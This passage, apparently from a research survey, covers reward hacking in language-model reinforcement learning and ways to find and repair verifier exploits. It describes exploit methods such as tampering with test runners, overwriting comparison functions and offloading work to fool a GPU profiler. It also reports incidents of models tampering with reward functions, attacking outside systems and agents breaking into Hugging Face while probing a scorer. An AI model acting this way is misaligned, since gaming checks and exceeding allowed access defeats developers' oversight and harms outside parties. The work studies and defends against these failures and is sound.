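As a approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. As a grows, it increasingly depends on the outputs whose probability has risen most, and as a goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old probability. The researchers prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi budget bounds how far the proxy reward can rise.

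They tested this by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, to make the tails heavy. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score for the policy rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. The tails were artificial, and the stronger reward model was only a stand-in for true quality. They also gave every penalty the same weight. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order a increases, so part of the benefit may have come from a tighter limit rather than a differently shaped one.

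### Starting policy or final policy

An exploit's probability can change a great deal during training. Suppose an exploit takes three actions, and the starting policy takes each one 1% of the time when it has the chance, so the whole exploit has a probability of one in a million. If the first two actions also help with honest solutions, such as opening the test file and running it, training may raise each to 50%. The exploit now has a probability of one in 400, though it has never earned a reward. A search limited to outputs with a probability of at least one in 100,000 under the starting policy would have excluded it.

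The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) on which outputs an expert should label before a designer repairs a language-model judge and trains against it. The usual choice is a sample from the starting policy. The paper's alternative, envelope sampling, is to train a policy against the unrepaired judge, sample from that policy, and favour its less probable outputs.

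They tried both on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored completeness, so it rewarded notes with plausible but invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model on the repaired judge.

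| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stand-in physician |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after a repair based on the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after a repair based on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Notes from the starting policy seldom contained the problem, so the repair based on them missed it. The envelope repair prevented the hacking, but quality was barely better than the untrained model's. The results are averages over three training seeds, and a language model played the physician.

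In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge favoured agreement with the user. The model was wrong on 3.1% of questions, so a designer sampling from it would need more than 14,000 draws to label every possible answer, compared with 450 for envelope sampling. The model could choose only between the right answer and the user's, which makes the comparison clean but doesn't test how hard it is to find exploits in open text.

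Sampling only from the final policy can miss exploits, because training concentrates on whatever the judge overrates most. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that favouring less probable outputs was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts. The final policy may also have stopped using an exploit that it used earlier in training, as happened in one of Lyu's runs. A designer can address both problems by saving checkpoints from a pilot run and including an output in the search if any checkpoint gives it enough probability. This requires the pilot policy to change in roughly the same way as the target policy.

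### Choosing the size of the limit

The number of outputs sampled in the target run gives a first estimate of the probability floor. If a run samples 2 million outputs, an exploit needs a probability of at least 1 in 40 million to have a 5% chance of appearing. A floor at that level admits outputs with a surprisal of up to about 17.5 nats under the starting policy. The designer then needs to lower the floor to allow for drift during training. In the three-action example, training made the exploit 2,500 times more likely, which adds 7.8 nats, for a total of about 25.

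A limit of this size still excludes most gibberish. Kwa and colleagues' search found text about 1,340 nats from Llama 2, so the exact limit matters little for exploits like theirs. It matters most for fluent, unusual behaviour roughly 15 to 50 nats away.

Estimates of such small probabilities can be badly wrong. EleutherAI's first importance-sampling estimate was 11.5 nats too low, and an error that large could make a probability floor exclude an exploit the policy was already using. Planting exploits of known rarity in a pilot run would show how much margin the recipe needs.

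How wide the search should be also depends on how strongly the target run penalizes divergence from a trusted policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that lowering the weight on this penalty lets training exploit errors in the proxy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty drifted far from the starting policy and performed poorly, while a reward model designed to underrate unfamiliar responses made the penalty unnecessary. Designers who plan to train with a weak penalty, or none, therefore need a wider search unless their grader already gives unfamiliar text low scores.

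Designers can run the attacker at several limits, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80 nats, and record the highest-scoring wrong output at each. An exploit that appears at 10 nats needs to be fixed before the target run, but one that appears only at 80 may only need a monitor that raises an alarm if the policy starts to use it.

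## Can a weaker attacker test rewards for the strongest policy?

The developer of the most capable model in the world can test a reward with an attacker stronger than the pilot's policy, but not with one stronger than the policy the target run will produce, because no such optimizer exists. The attacker has to be an older model, a smaller one, or an earlier version of the policy itself, so by the end of the run it is at best as capable as the policy it stands in for.

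A weaker attacker can still be useful, because many exploits are far easier than the tasks they bypass. For example, it takes little skill to write a script that diagnoses disks by their file names. The danger is exploits that only the stronger model can carry out, and the attacker needs some other advantage to find those.

### Substitutes for capability

The cheapest substitute is access to the verifier's source code, which a policy in training usually lacks.

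More compute can also make up for a lack of skill. Suppose a strong attacker finds an exploit in one attempt out of ten, and a weak attacker in one out of a thousand. For a 95% chance of finding it, the strong attacker needs 29 attempts and the weak one needs about 3,000, which may well be practical for a developer. For comparison, *Terminal Wrench* reports more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks, or about 22 per task. But if the weak attacker can't carry out the exploit at all, more attempts won't help.

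Another way to use the compute is to repeat rounds of attack and repair. Each repair removes the exploit the attacker found most easily, so the attacker has to look for another. A developer can also run many attackers at once and let them share what they learn. On KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues let the attacker and the fixer on each task read notes from the other tasks, including notes on failed repairs.

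Human experts know what a task is for, so they may recognize an exploit that a language-model judge would miss. But they are slow, and their advantage may not last. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts that human attackers will become less effective once models surpass people in general capability, though it studied attacks on chat models' refusals, not on graders.

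Finally, the attacker can be a saved checkpoint of the policy being trained. A checkpoint is the closest available match to the current policy, but it always lags slightly behind.

### Repairs by a weaker model

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested several of these substitutes together, asking whether a weaker model with more compute could repair verifiers well enough to withstand attacks by stronger models. GPT-5.6-Luna attacked and repaired the verifiers on Terminal Bench and on SETA, the collection of automatically generated tasks, while GPT-5.6-Terra did so on KernelBench. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the repaired verifiers. The study builds on the hacker-fixer loop from *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). In that paper, one in six blind attacks on Terminal Bench still succeeded after Gemini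 3 Flash repaired the verifiers.

The main addition is verifier separation, which happens before any attack. A program runs the task's reference solution in a throwaway container and records which files it changes. It uses this record to write an output specification, which lists the files the verifier will receive. When an agent finishes the task, the program copies only those files into a fresh sandbox that holds the verifier. If the agent has tampered with the shell or the test runner, the tampered copy doesn't reach that sandbox.

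Separation protects the verifier only if the list is narrow enough. The first list is deliberately broad, usually including the agent's whole working directory, so that honest solutions don't fail because a file is missing. The fixer can therefore narrow the list as well as change the verifier. When the researchers froze the list, Opus 5 succeeded in 86.6% of its verifier-aware attacks on the finished verifiers, compared with 63.1% when the fixer could edit it.

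The hacker gets three attempts per round, with the current verifier and list in front of it, and the loop runs for at most 15 rounds. Each repair must pass three validation gates:

1. A reviewing model compares the task before and after the repair, and rejects the repair if it weakens or hides a real check.
2. A program replays every honest solution collected so far.
3. A fresh solver attempts the original task without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. If it succeeds, its solution joins the collection.

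If a repair fails a gate, the fixer sees the reason and tries again. The third gate can catch problems that the second misses. In one task, agents had to write a command-line program that classifies images. One repair accepted all 11 known solutions but left a file that the fresh solver's program needed off the list. The solver failed, so the fixer restored the file and kept its new checks.

The table covers 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. Each cell lists the rate for the original task, then after separation alone, then after the full loop.

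| Model | Successful blind attacks | Successful verifier-aware attacks | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 91.2% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 94.4% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 81.4% → 79.1% |

Separation alone removed more than half of the successful blind attacks by Sol and Opus 5. It was even more effective against attackers with descriptions of published exploits, most of which tamper with the programs that launch the tests. Separation cut Opus 5's success rate with these hints from 95.4% to 18.3%, and the loop reduced it to 5.2%. But separation did little against attackers who could read the verifier, where almost all of the improvement came from the loop.

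The other two benchmarks show that results depend heavily on the environment. On KernelBench, separation also moved the timing of the code outside the process that runs it, and blind attacks rarely succeeded even before the loop began. After the loop, 44.0% to 81.1% of verifier-aware attacks still succeeded. On SETA, which most resembles the tasks that developers generate in bulk for training, 20.2% to 35.1% of blind attacks and 66.2% to 74.2% of verifier-aware attacks still succeeded. Repairs there also lowered Gemini's rate of honest solutions by 8 percentage points.

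### Repeated repair against one-off repair

The researchers tested whether the rounds mattered by comparing the loop with a one-off repair. For each task, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated verifier, within 45 attempts, and asked the fixer to block them all at once. They tried this with and without the validation gates. The table shows the results with Opus 5 as both the attacker and the solver.

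| State of the verifiers | Successful blind attacks | Successful verifier-aware attacks | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One-off repair with validation | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One-off repair without validation | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Loop, after 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop, after 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
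| Loop, after 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Loop, after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The full loop is more fairly compared with the validated one-off repair, since the other version gains much of its resistance by rejecting honest work. Zeng and colleagues warn that the full loop used more compute, about $153 in model fees against $25. The early rounds suggest that compute doesn't fully explain the loop's advantage. After two rounds, the hacker had made at most six attempts per task, yet the verifiers already resisted Opus 5 better than those from the validated one-off repair.

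A task in which agents had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, shows why. The fixer blocked one exploit by adding its own tests, and the hacker then disabled the function those tests used to compare answers. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote it, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests themselves. The one-off repair also added tests but kept the vulnerable comparison function, because no collected attack had needed to touch it. Opus 5 later hacked the one-off repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

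Additional rounds helped much less when the weaker hacker couldn't read the verifier. Opus 5's blind success rate against the resulting verifiers was 26.8% after two rounds and 25.8% after fifteen, whereas it fell to 12.1% when the weaker hacker had source access. The loop without source access cost only $56, probably because the hacker stopped finding exploits sooner. Compute therefore seems to substitute for capability only while the attacker has enough information to keep finding new exploits.

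Even with source access, Opus 5's blind success rate hardly changed after the fifth round. Its verifier-aware rate was still falling, by about four points over the last five rounds. More rounds would probably lower the verifier-aware rate further, but only on tasks where the weaker hacker still finds an attack that works, since the loop normally stops once a round of attacks fails.

### Two readings of the result

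On the optimistic reading, a weaker model removed most of the exploits a policy in training could use, because such a policy normally can't read its verifier. Before hardening, Opus 5 hacked 295 tasks blind across the three benchmarks. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them (68%). Three failures are weak evidence about any one task, since an exploit that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. But the remaining successes on Terminal Bench came from 18 of the 102 tasks, where about two in three attempts succeeded. A developer could drop those tasks if it had the stronger attacker that identified them.

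The pessimistic reading is that a strong attacker with source access still succeeded in 40% to 63% of its attempts, even after a weaker model had searched for exploits with the same access. Opus 5 hacked 73 of the 102 tasks at least once. The repairs removed about half of Gemini's verifier-aware successes but only about a third of Opus 5's, which may mean they hold up worse against stronger models. But three attackers are too few to establish a trend, and Gemini's blind attacks fell by the smallest proportion.

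One KernelBench task was to average a large table of numbers quickly on a GPU. After five accepted repairs, Terra failed three times to exploit the verifier, and the loop marked it as robust. Opus 5 then found that it could do the calculation on the CPU and send the GPU only trivial work. Because the profiler timed the GPU, it reported a huge speedup. Terra's failure to find this exploit did not show whether a stronger model could.

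The difficulty of a target run's tasks partly determines which reading applies, because an exploit spreads only if it passes more often than the average output. Opus 5 solved 91% of the hardened Terminal Bench tasks honestly, so a cheat that worked 12% of the time would die out there, but it would spread on tasks that a policy solves 5% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test tasks of that kind. Luna could both solve and hack all 102 of their tasks, because the third gate requires a solver that can do the task. A frontier developer wants to train on tasks that no existing model solves reliably. On those tasks, exploits gain the most and a weaker solver is least able to check a repair. If there is also no reference solution, the developer can't easily tell a hard task from one that a repair has made impossible.

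The researchers also used Sol to judge which attacks were real hacks. If Sol missed some of the subtler ones, the true success rates are higher, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger judge to catch those misses. Most importantly, the researchers did not train any policy on the repaired verifiers, which they leave to future work. Their results therefore describe models that were told to cheat and had three attempts, whereas a policy in training isn't told to cheat but has many thousands of attempts and learns from each score.

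### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' accounts suggest that repairing exploits may be as hard as finding them. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that by spring, reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". By then, it was using automated review to check all its environments before and during training runs.

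Anthropic says this happened because it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide about each one that the systems flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training. These cases don't show that the automated reviewers were too weak to find the exploits, although Anthropic says some flaws did escape detection. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it put them back only after fixing them.

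Automated repair could relieve such a bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues estimate that hardening cost $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. At the SETA price, 10,000 tasks would cost about $16,500, although the estimates exclude some judging and review. The repairs may not hold against the next policy. In a later assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

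Besides wasting training, missed exploits can lead a model to behave harmfully. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments, each of which had been hacked in a real training run or found hackable in review. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward function and attacked outside systems to do well on its tasks. Anthropic's production models did not behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The company suspects that flawed environments contributed to its real incidents but doesn't claim they were the only cause.

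An incident at OpenAI casts doubt on the assumption that a policy will stay blind to how it is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, and by cooperating they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they could pass only by using an exploit.

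This happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would teach a policy to do the same. But it weakens the optimistic reading of the October study, because that reading assumes the policy doesn't know what its verifier checks, and sufficiently capable agents may go looking for that information. A stress test with one attacker would also miss exploits that take many agents. Better attackers would not have solved another part of the problem, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to that article, OpenAI's own report found that the company had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

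### Attacking with each new checkpoint

A frontier developer can continue its stress test during the target run, using each new checkpoint as an attacker as the policy improves. The developer copies the checkpoint into an isolated sandbox, gives it the verifier's source code and tells it to look for exploits. It then confirms the exploits, repairs the verifier and continues training. Zeng and colleagues suggest that their loop could run alongside training in this way.

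Using the latest checkpoint as the attacker narrows the gap between attacker and policy to the progress made since that checkpoint. The attacker also knows more than the policy and has explicit instructions to cheat, which may make up for the small remaining gap. Because the checkpoint can solve tasks that an older model can't, it can also test whether repairs still allow honest solutions. The approach is weakest where capability jumps suddenly, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, because the checkpoint before the jump may be unable to use the exploit that the next one finds. The test is also uninformative if the checkpoint doesn't search hard, because it could miss exploits.

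The interval between attacks also matters. When each reward changes the policy a lot, even a rare exploit can take over in well under 100 steps. A developer who attacked every 200 steps could find no exploit in the verifier at one test and a thoroughly corrupted policy at the next. With the lower learning rates in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits took much longer to spread, so attacking every 200 steps might be enough.

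Continuous checks can cover the time between attacks. *No Free Checker* recommends scoring the policy's attempts with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. If only the training verifier's score rises, the developer has a reason to attack immediately. The developer can also audit a sample of outputs and use the results to correct the training updates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that such a correction reduced hacking and increased correctness, but only in small simulated problems where the learner makes one choice per prompt.

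When an attack reveals an exploit, the developer must decide whether to continue from the current checkpoint or go back to an earlier one. Repairing the verifier is probably enough if the policy rarely uses the exploit, but it may come too late if the exploit has already shaped the policy's behaviour elsewhere. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits.

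Repairing the verifier mid-run also makes scores from before and after the repair hard to compare. Scores usually fall when an exploit stops earning reward, and a developer who sees only the reward curve can't tell whether the drop came from the repair or from the policy getting worse. Scoring a stored set of outputs with both the old and new verifiers would separate the two effects.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how stopping for repairs can delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy for two weeks while it hardened and attacked its research environments. It also extended its improved reward models to more stages of training. Its largest planned run was delayed longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the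 models' behaviour, and restarted on 28 August under new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These measures addressed security as well as rewards, and OpenAI has not published how many exploits they uncovered.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test for later models by taking the hardest tasks from the evaluation and adding tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while the newer and more capable Astra never did. A developer can run such a test on every checkpoint to see whether a known kind of cheating has returned. But OpenAI built the test around what earlier models had done, so it can't reveal an exploit that only Astra could carry out.
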